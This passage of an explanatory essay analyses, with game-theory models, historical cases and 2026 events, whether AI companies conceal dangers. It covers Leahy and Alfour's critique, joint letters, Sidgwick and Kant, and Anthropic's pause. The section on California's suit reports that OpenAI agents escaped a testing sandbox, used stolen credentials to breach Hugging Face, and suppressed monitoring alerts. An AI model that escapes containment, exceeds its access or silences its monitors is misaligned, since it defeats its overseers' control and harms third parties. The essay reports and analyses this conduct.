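Many people also sincerely disagreed with Leahy and Alfour. Some critics thought that a regulator could reduce the risk to below 5% by enforcing good scaling policies, so they weren't hiding a belief that only stopping would be enough. Others wished that AI development would stop, but expected that trying to stop it would fail and make extinction more likely. Leahy and Alfour had singled out the researcher Paul Christiano for his silence. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and often said the risk would be lower if developers could coordinate to build AI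 later and more slowly.

Critics also pointed out that a public speaker gets few words and has limited credibility, and may not want to use either on a proposal that has no chance. That is a good reason to start with the milder proposal, but it doesn't justify misleading a legislator who asks directly how bad the danger is.

### How agreement stays hidden

The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure *preference falsification*. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. Many citizens had opposed their governments in private while supporting them in public, so each underestimated how many others would join a protest.

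Suppose ten leaders of AI companies all privately favor a slowdown. The first will say so publicly even if nobody else has. The second will speak once one other leader has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first leader speaks, which prompts the second to speak, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

Now suppose the second leader is slightly more cautious and waits for two others instead of one. The first leader speaks, but nobody else is willing to speak second, so the other nine stay silent. An outsider who heard only one leader might conclude that the other nine disagreed, although all ten want the same thing in both cases. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978, with a hundred potential rioters.

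Private conversations may not be enough to fix this. Suppose companies A and B each want to be careful, but only if the other will be too, as in the stag hunt. Each learns in confidence that the other is worried about the danger. A still doesn't know that B knows A is worried, so A may fear that B expects a race and will start one. They lack *common knowledge*, meaning that both know a fact, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A public statement can create common knowledge if each company sees the other hear it.

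### Does plain speaking work?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), thinks that many speakers overestimate the downside of being frank. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recalls urging the guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe people out, perhaps starting within three years.

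Soares also cites the reception of a blunt book on the subject that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised the book strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. That looks like preference falsification, although the members may have praised the book just to be polite.

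The evidence from legislation is harder to interpret. Soares had advised a friend helping to draft SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic wanted to amend, to make it explicitly about the threat of extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, the friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid, because it seemed suspicious to respond to a threat to everyone's life by requiring annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

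Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see whose support it would have gained. Shlegeris also attributes almost all of the shift in opinion in Washington to improvements in AI. Soares recalls saying at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would improve the public debate. On that view, the first people to speak plainly bear most of the disadvantages, while much of the benefit goes to those who speak after them. This could explain why too few people speak first even if Soares is right.

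Another commenter, who puts the risk closer to 25%, couldn't honestly say that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without knowing how it would stop. They compared calling for a stop in that way to Iranian leftists' wanting to end the Shah's regime, when a great deal depended on how it ended.

### Joint statements

With a joint statement, nobody has to speak first. In the example where only one leader spoke, suppose an organizer collects signatures privately and promises to publish them only if at least three people sign. The first leader can sign, and so can the two who are each waiting for two others to speak. Once those three names appear, the leader who was waiting for three joins, and eventually all ten speak.

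Organizers can also attract signatures by asking for less. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign a March 2023 letter calling for a pause, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Two months later, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as Time reported, but didn't call for any restrictions. People outside the companies have less to lose from strong wording. An October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

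The 2023 sentence is weak evidence of what each executive privately believed, since someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50%. It is also weak evidence of their plans, because it committed them to nothing. But signing it made it common knowledge that the heads of three rival companies considered the danger respectable enough to mention. Soares advises people to cite such company leaders when someone dismisses the danger, so the signatures may have made it easier for others to speak.

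### The employees' letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder points out that the letter asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. A copy of the signature list in *Pacing the Frontier* by akrolsmir (2026) contains 1,134 employees of AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

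In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the letter's wording for letting people with very different views sign it. He quotes three signers from OpenAI. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. The third opposed stopping altogether.

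He also quotes Soares, who called the letter progress but "still softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed", which Soares compares to engineers saying the same about a bridge that might collapse. Soares suspects that the phrase "emerging risks" makes readers think of today's security failures, while many signers mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but says this was deliberate and correct, because a call to "stop" would have lost many signatures.

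Because of that ambiguity, employees who want to slow down now learn little from the letter about how many colleagues agree. Suppose 30% of a company's employees want to slow down now, 50% want only the option to do so, and 20% want neither. If everyone in the first two groups signs, an employee who sees a colleague's name on the letter should think there is a 37.5% chance that the colleague wants to slow down now, up from 30%. Employees do learn from the letter that most of the staff want at least the option.

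Most employees also risked little by signing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Even so, 267 of the people on the list signed anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have feared consequences at work. According to a tally that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The rest may have disagreed, stayed out of public debates or never seen the letter, so these figures don't measure private opinion.

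A company's endorsement of the letter was slightly better evidence of its intentions than a promise to be careful, because a company that planned to cheat on a future agreement would have a reason to oppose tools that could expose it. But such a company could still endorse the letter safely if it expected the government to do nothing.

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger signed. Six weeks later they said publicly that AI could kill everyone, which nobody could have learned from their signatures. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. That counts against the idea that his warning was marketing.

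Coxon's message was not new. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference more to reach and political timing than to the argument. Small differences in an audience's readiness can have large effects, as in the example of the ten leaders, but view counts measure attention rather than agreement.

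### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his call for a slowdown at 10 a.m. on September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

This looks like the ten leaders speaking in turn, and some of the executives may have been waiting for a rival to go first. But Altman had already shared some of his view on a podcast after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The executives' beliefs may also have changed after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Its promoters hailed it as a "generational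 leap" toward AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Political pressure is another possible explanation. Members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by someone else. Preference falsification can also exaggerate concern. Once concern about AI becomes popular, people who don't share it have a reason to pretend they do, so the later endorsements are weaker evidence of private belief than the first.

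The statements agreeing that AI should slow down were mostly non-binding and hard to verify, but Amodei also promised something that others could check. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. The posts by Musk and Hassabis that Berkowitz quotes contain no such commitment.

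The four statements at least made it harder for any of these executives to claim to be the only one who would support a slowdown. But the statements didn't define "slow", so each executive could still expect the others to give up more than they intended to.

### Secret exceptions to honesty

Some of the people Leahy and Alfour criticized thought tactical silence would make a catastrophe less likely. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known defense of this kind of reasoning in *The Methods of Ethics*. He judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness, and argued that it can be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do or recommend openly, because the open example would do harm.

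Other philosophers have used publicity as a test. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. John Rawls required that people be able to accept principles of justice knowing that everyone else accepts them too. Sissela Bok applied a similar idea to lying by asking whether the liar could justify the lie to reasonable people, including those it would deceive.

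A company can openly say that it will withhold the details of a cyberattack, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic discoveries. But if it announced that it understates dangers whenever it expects the public to overreact, people would stop believing its reassurances. Bok's test is stricter than Kant's because a policy must be justifiable to reasonable people as well as survive being made public. A company that publicly adopts a weak safety test can still keep people calm, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, so its policy passes Kant's test. But reasonable people would ask why it didn't choose a better safety test.

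Sidgwick's defense also depends on few people using it. A secret exception does little damage to trust if almost everyone else is honest, but an executive who finds the argument convincing should expect other executives to find it convincing too. Leahy and Alfour make the related point that leaders' dishonesty spreads to the people around them. They think people should be honest even when honesty seems to make disaster more likely. Someone who doesn't go that far can still support a milder policy and pass the publicity test if they say that the policy is their second choice.

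## What does concealment cost once it is found out?

Sidgwick's secret exceptions to honesty do little damage only while they stay secret. A company that hides its plans or its fears must consider that an employee may leak the truth, a court may obtain its records, or an accident may reveal the danger. The harm from exposure would depend largely on how much the company still needs people to believe it.

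### Why repeated dealings reward honesty

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Words alone can't establish reliability, so people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even an untrustworthy adviser therefore has a reason to be honest for a while. As Morris (1997) summarizes the result, a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

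Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve two of a company's models, one after the other. Each is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and only the company knows which. An opportunistic company gains 2 if the regulator approves a dangerous first model and 10 if it approves a dangerous second one. The regulator learns the truth after each decision and never again believes a company that lied.

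If the first model is dangerous, an opportunist could gain 2 by lying, but it would give up a 50% chance of gaining 10 later, so it tells the truth. If the second model is dangerous, the opportunist lies, because it has no later gain to lose. If the larger gain came first, it would lie immediately.

The regulator may understand this and still believe the company. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is honest whatever the stakes. In half of all cases, the second model is safe and the company says so. In another 10% of cases, the model is dangerous and an opportunist calls it safe. So when the company calls the model safe, it is right 50 times out of 60, or 83% of the time. A regulator that needs to be 75% sure will approve the model. The company's honesty about the first model doesn't affect this figure, because an opportunist would have been just as honest.

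This argument requires some doubt about the company's motives. If everyone knew it was an opportunist, nobody would believe what it said about its final model. It would then have no trust to protect when it described the model before that, and so on back to the first. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a little uncertainty about players' payoffs can be enough to make reputation matter.

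The stakes for AI companies may also grow with each model. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a similar relationship, except that the person with uncertain motives receives the information instead of giving it. That person sometimes acts against their immediate interest to keep receiving honest information, if large enough stakes lie ahead. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them. But a good record on small stakes is only limited evidence of what someone will do when the largest decision arrives.

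### When the winner no longer needs trust

The value of a reputation also depends on how long the company is likely to need it. Suppose trust is worth 3 a year to a company, and a lie would bring it 10 once but destroy that trust from the following year. If there is a 90% chance each year that the company will still need trust the next year, its future trust is worth 3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27, so it gains more by being honest. If the chance is only 50%, future trust is worth 3 and the company gains more by lying. The gains are equal at about 77%. Leaders who expect the AI race to end soon therefore have less reason to protect their company's reputation, even if they are wrong about the date.

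Whether concealment is rational also depends on the size of the prize. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100 if it is honest, and concealing a danger would raise that chance to 55%. The expected gain from concealment is 5. There is also a 40% chance that someone will expose the concealment, in which case the company would lose 20 in customers, staff and goodwill. The expected loss is 8, so honesty is better by 3.

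Now suppose the winner's AI would give it a lead that no customer or regulator could take away, so it would no longer need anyone's trust. Exposure would then hurt the company only if it lost, which happens 45% of the time when it conceals. The expected cost falls to 0.45 × 8 = 3.6, so concealment is better by 1.4.

This assumes that exposure comes after the race. If half of all exposures came earlier, while the company still needed investors and staff, it would lose an average of 4 from them whether or not it went on to win. It would lose another 1.8 from later exposures, for a total of 5.8, and honesty would again be slightly better. The result also depends on whether winning brings lasting dominance. If it doesn't, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, a damaged reputation would still hurt the winner.

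### Trust after a broken promise

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) measured how well trust recovers after deception. In each round, 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, could keep $6 or pass it to an anonymous partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Half of the participants also received false promises before the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you."

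Participants who had received no false promises gradually came to trust the partner again. Among participants who received no later message, Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that deception lowered the long-run chance of passing the money by 37 percentage points. A promise to behave better raised passing in the third round by 58 points among people the partner hadn't deceived, but had little effect among people the partner had deceived. An apology alone had no significant effect in either group.

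The lies were profitable only for a short time. Averaged over the different later messages, a deceptive partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a partner who made no false promises. Over the next four rounds, it would have earned $3.95 a round instead of $6.48. The loss of trust therefore cancelled the initial gain of about $7 by the third of those four rounds. Participants also passed less money in the final round, after the experimenters announced it was the last. They may have reasoned that a partner with no future rounds had less reason to be fair.

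The experiment probably makes recovery look too easy, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept the money. A customer who leaves an AI company can't easily see how it would have treated them. The long-run figures are also projections from only seven rounds between strangers.

The results suggest one reason a company might prefer silence to a lie. The partner who sent no messages in the first two rounds took as much money as the one who lied, yet regained more trust. But the silent partner hadn't concealed a known danger, so the experiment doesn't show that people would forgive a company that did.

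### Low trust in the whole industry

Polls show that AI companies don't have much public trust to lose. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. In a 2026 Pew survey described by The Next Web (2026), 59% of respondents had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly.

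These figures don't measure the effect of deception. Gallup asked about businesses in general, and people may distrust them because of other worries, such as job losses, which 79% expect AI to cause. Overall trust was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

People distinguish between companies to some extent. Axios (2026) ranked Anthropic 15th for reputation among 100 well-known brands. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024, so opinions of a company may depend partly on politics. A good reputation doesn't necessarily bring ordinary users. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults had used OpenAI's ChatGPT and only 6% had used Anthropic's Claude.

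When people judge the industry as a whole, a company caught deceiving them bears only part of the damage. Suppose a company gains 5 from concealment, and exposure would make the industry lose 20 in trust, spread equally over five companies. The company responsible would lose 4, and with a 40% chance of exposure its expected loss would be 1.6, well below its gain. Its honest competitors would bear most of the industry's loss.

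### Cigarettes and oil

Companies in other industries have kept dangers secret for decades. In January 1954, most of the large American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to put people's health above every other business consideration. In 1963, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were reporting on leaked Brown & Williamson documents, 31 years after the general counsel's memo.

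The penalties took even longer. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They then raised cigarette prices, so smokers paid much of the settlement. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, which they denied. An appeals court had already barred the government from seeking their past profits, and the corrective statements that Kessler ordered began to appear only in 2017.

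The case against Exxon is less clear. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, told its executives that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in a speech in Beijing that waiting 20 years to act was very unlikely to significantly affect temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. InsideClimate News published an account of the internal research in 2015. The company, now ExxonMobil, replied that reporters had quoted its documents selectively and that its scientists had published their climate research openly. In 2019 it won a case in which New York accused it of misleading investors about how it accounted for the costs of climate policy. That case didn't settle whether the company had misled the public about climate science.

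Such delays greatly weaken the threat of exposure. In the earlier example, a company that lost its reputation the year after a lie gave up 27. If the truth came out 30 years later, the same loss would be worth only about 1.1 when the company decided whether to lie, far less than the 10 it would gain. The executives who made the decision would probably have retired by then.

AI companies can't count on concealment lasting that long. Their engineers move between rivals, outsiders can test many of their models, and a failure may occur on someone else's computers.

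### California's suit against OpenAI

According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that the AI behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment. It had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days, and adds that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

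State officials soon began questioning OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a coalition of 15 states. California had opened a formal investigation by the end of August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16.

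California alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The California Attorney General's Office claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its defenses were inadequate. It also claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

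If OpenAI's leaders knew that agents were escaping and still told the public that testing was under strict control, they lied. If they missed the signs, the company may have been careless without being deceptive, unless it knew that its monitoring was too weak to support what it said.

The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone doesn't show how serious the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

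OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It says it published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. It also says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

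If California proves its claims, the cost to OpenAI could be trivial or very large. Smalley reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and repayment of money that people and organizations lost. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. Boone reports that California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter more than the penalties.

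Some of California's evidence came from OpenAI itself. According to Boone, the complaint cites not only the 80 incidents but also OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Companies might conclude that what they disclose will be used against them. In the example where honesty beat concealment by 3, concealment would become the better choice again if honest disclosure led to lawsuits costing 4. A state that wants companies to keep reporting incidents therefore has to penalize hidden dangers more heavily than disclosed ones.

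### What the government loses

Concealment can also harm governments by leading them to choose the wrong rules. Suppose AI agents escape from testing 100 times a year across the industry, and each escape has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. A rule that prevented every escape would save $1 billion a year on average. If the rule cost $400 million a year, a well-informed government would adopt it. But if companies reported only 20 escapes, the rule would appear to save just $200 million, and the government would reject it.

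Delay makes the error more expensive. If the true number of escapes doubled each year, 700 would occur over the first three years and cause an expected $7 billion of damage, while the rule would have cost $1.2 billion. A company that weighs a gain of 5 against its own expected loss of 8 does not count any of this difference.

Once people discover that a company has misled them, the government may also ignore the company's true warnings. Suppose the government thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real and will act only if that chance exceeds 50%. It believes a company it trusts would issue a warning in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 5% of cases where it isn't. A warning from that company raises its estimate to 67%, so it acts. If it believes a company that has misled people would also issue warnings in 40% of the cases where the danger isn't real, the same warning raises its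 estimate to only 20%, so it doesn't act.

If a company is caught hiding a danger, its reassurances should, in principle, lose more credibility than its warnings, because a company that wants to look safe has no reason to invent a danger. But people who learn that a company says what suits it may also suspect that its warnings are self-serving. Altman voiced this kind of suspicion when he complained about "fear-based marketing."

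Fear of such suspicion can keep honest advisers from saying what they think, too. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist, but whose honest advice on one issue matches what many racists recommend. Giving that advice would help the policymaker now, but whatever the outcome, it would make the social scientist look more likely to be racist, and the policymaker would give less weight to their later advice. The social scientist may therefore recommend something else, even if they care only about helping the policymaker. An AI company that sincerely favors a rule that would also hurt its competitors faces a similar choice.

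Morris's model has an equilibrium in which the honest adviser tells the truth if the current decision is important enough. If the decision is unimportant enough, the advice conveys no information. Concern for reputation is therefore more likely to suppress warnings about minor failures than warnings about a catastrophe, although minor failures may be the first evidence that a catastrophe is possible.

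## Can laws and outside checks make honesty the better strategy?

Fear for its reputation won't keep a company honest if its leaders expect the race to end before anyone finds out the truth. Outsiders then can't tell honest companies from dishonest ones. An honest company can try to prove its intentions with a *costly signal*, an act that is worthwhile for a company with good intentions but not for one with bad intentions. Governments can help by creating a *lying cost*, a penalty for the false statement itself, or by having outsiders check what companies say.

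### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use four kinds of signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The last column gives possible equivalents for an AI company.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Possible example for an AI company |
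|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A pledge with a penalty for breaking it |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Canceling a profitable product |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | A long contract with outside safety researchers |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that a third party returns if the company keeps its pledge |

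Their model is about states, but it can be adapted to a company that wants a regulator's permission to train a very powerful AI system. The company pledges to put safety first even when it is far ahead. A sincere company would gain nothing by breaking the pledge, and an opportunist would gain 10. If the regulator refuses permission, either type of company loses 4.

A sunk cost can't distinguish a sincere company from an opportunist. A sincere company would sacrifice up to 4 to get permission. An opportunist would sacrifice up to 14, because permission saves it from losing 4 and lets it gain 10 later. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the opportunist would also deter the sincere company. Installment costs can't distinguish them either, for the same reason.

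Tying hands works better. If breaking the pledge carries a penalty of 12, an opportunist that broke it would end up with −2, so it keeps the pledge. Both companies sign, and the regulator still doesn't know which is sincere, but it no longer needs to because both will keep the pledge.

A penalty can also reveal which companies are sincere if an opportunist would lose enough by keeping the pledge. Suppose it would lose 5, perhaps because it is more afraid of being overtaken, and the penalty for breaking the pledge is 16. An opportunist that signs gets −5 if it keeps the pledge and −6 if it breaks it. It gets −4 if it doesn't sign, so it would rather not sign. The sincere company signs, keeps the pledge and loses nothing. A deposit of 16 would have the same effect.

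Patell and Guest give two reasons why such signals might fail. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to whoever controls very powerful AI (the *power shift* problem), and sincere leaders may change their minds or lose their jobs (the *type shift* problem). If refusing permission would do the public 4 units of harm and a broken pledge would do 40, the regulator should refuse whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of a type shift, unless the penalty would also restrain the new leaders.

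Companies have a large advantage over states in making credible promises, because a government can enforce those promises. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its word, but they worry that a dominant America might take the chips back. A company could make a similar arrangement with an independent data center, and a court could enforce it. A company may also lose more support at home than a state would if it breaks a promise. American voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, but customers and employees can leave a company that misled them.

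A paper that judged AI companies by their signals caused a dispute at OpenAI in 2023. That October, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, which treated the safety report OpenAI released with GPT-4 as a costly signal but said the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed it. It credited Anthropic with restraint for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until a rival had released something similar. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that Altman told colleagues he had reprimanded her because he considered criticism from a board member damaging while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She left the board after Altman was dismissed and reinstated that November.

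Altman had a point about how much weight Toner's words carried. Readers have more reason to believe a critic who could lose something by criticizing. CSET also warned that signals can be noisy and can involve trade-offs between transparency, privacy and security. For example, outsiders can't learn anything from a company's decision to hold back an unannounced product until the company explains it, and then they have to take its word for the reason.

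### Is Anthropic's six-week delay a costly signal?

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

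Both descriptions can be accurate, because customers may get the next model six weeks late while Anthropic's researchers keep working on the methods that later models will use. The two-to-three-day estimate measures the benefit to the public, not Anthropic's sacrifice, and a company can give up a lot without making anyone much safer. But the estimate suggests that the delay puts Anthropic at little disadvantage in the race to build the most powerful systems.

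Whether the delay separates sincere companies from opportunists depends on how much they gain from the publicity. Suppose a company that delays loses sales and competitive position worth 6 and gains good publicity worth 3. A company that cares about safety also values the safer model at 4, so it gains 1 overall. A company indifferent to safety would lose 3, so only the first would delay. If the publicity were worth 8, both companies would delay.

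*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had raised $81 billion by selling shares earlier that month, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A 7% rise from the offering price would earn holders $5.7 billion on those shares alone.

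That doesn't show that Anthropic expected a reward when it decided to wait. Investors may also have been reacting to something else. Nolan mentions unconfirmed rumors from that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Or investors may have concluded that a company able to wait must be comfortably ahead, in which case the delay would have partly served to advertise Anthropic's lead.

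Outsiders also need to know whether the delay is real. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term *fakeability* for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. A third didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because faking one now would waste trust for little gain. An opportunist in Sobel's model of credibility would reason the same way.

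Anthropic's staff changes look harder to fake. Amodei says the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic gives up the other work these employees could be doing for as long as they stay in their new roles, though it could move them back.

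Anthropic's new waiting period may slow progress more than the delay does. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

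In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing to 85. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company could also end it without breaking a promise.

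Once the six-week pretraining delay is over, Anthropic can't recover most of what it gave up, whatever it does next. The delay is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic cares about safety now, but very weak evidence of what it would do if it were about to win. After earlier temporary slowdowns by AI companies, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

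### What California forbids companies to say

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalizes lying about the gravest dangers of AI. The law forbids developers of the largest AI models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety framework, which the law requires them to publish. The ban doesn't cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

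This goes further than a ban on lying. An executive who believes the risk is 20% and says 2% is not acting in good faith. One who sincerely believes 2% but has ignored strong evidence against it may fail the reasonableness test. The word "misleading" could also cover a true statement that leaves out an essential condition, as the British government's assurances about beef did.

In other ways the law is narrow. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an AI acting without meaningful oversight, or a model that evades control. The ban would not normally cover a company that misstates its progress to fool a rival.

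SB 53 also limits silence, even though silence isn't a false statement. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive details, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers then at least know that the company is withholding something, which investors in Dye's model of disclosure could not know.

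The law also makes it harder for a large developer to abandon its safety framework quietly. The developer must follow the framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still weaken a pledge when a rival catches up, but it can't let regulators go on relying on the old one.

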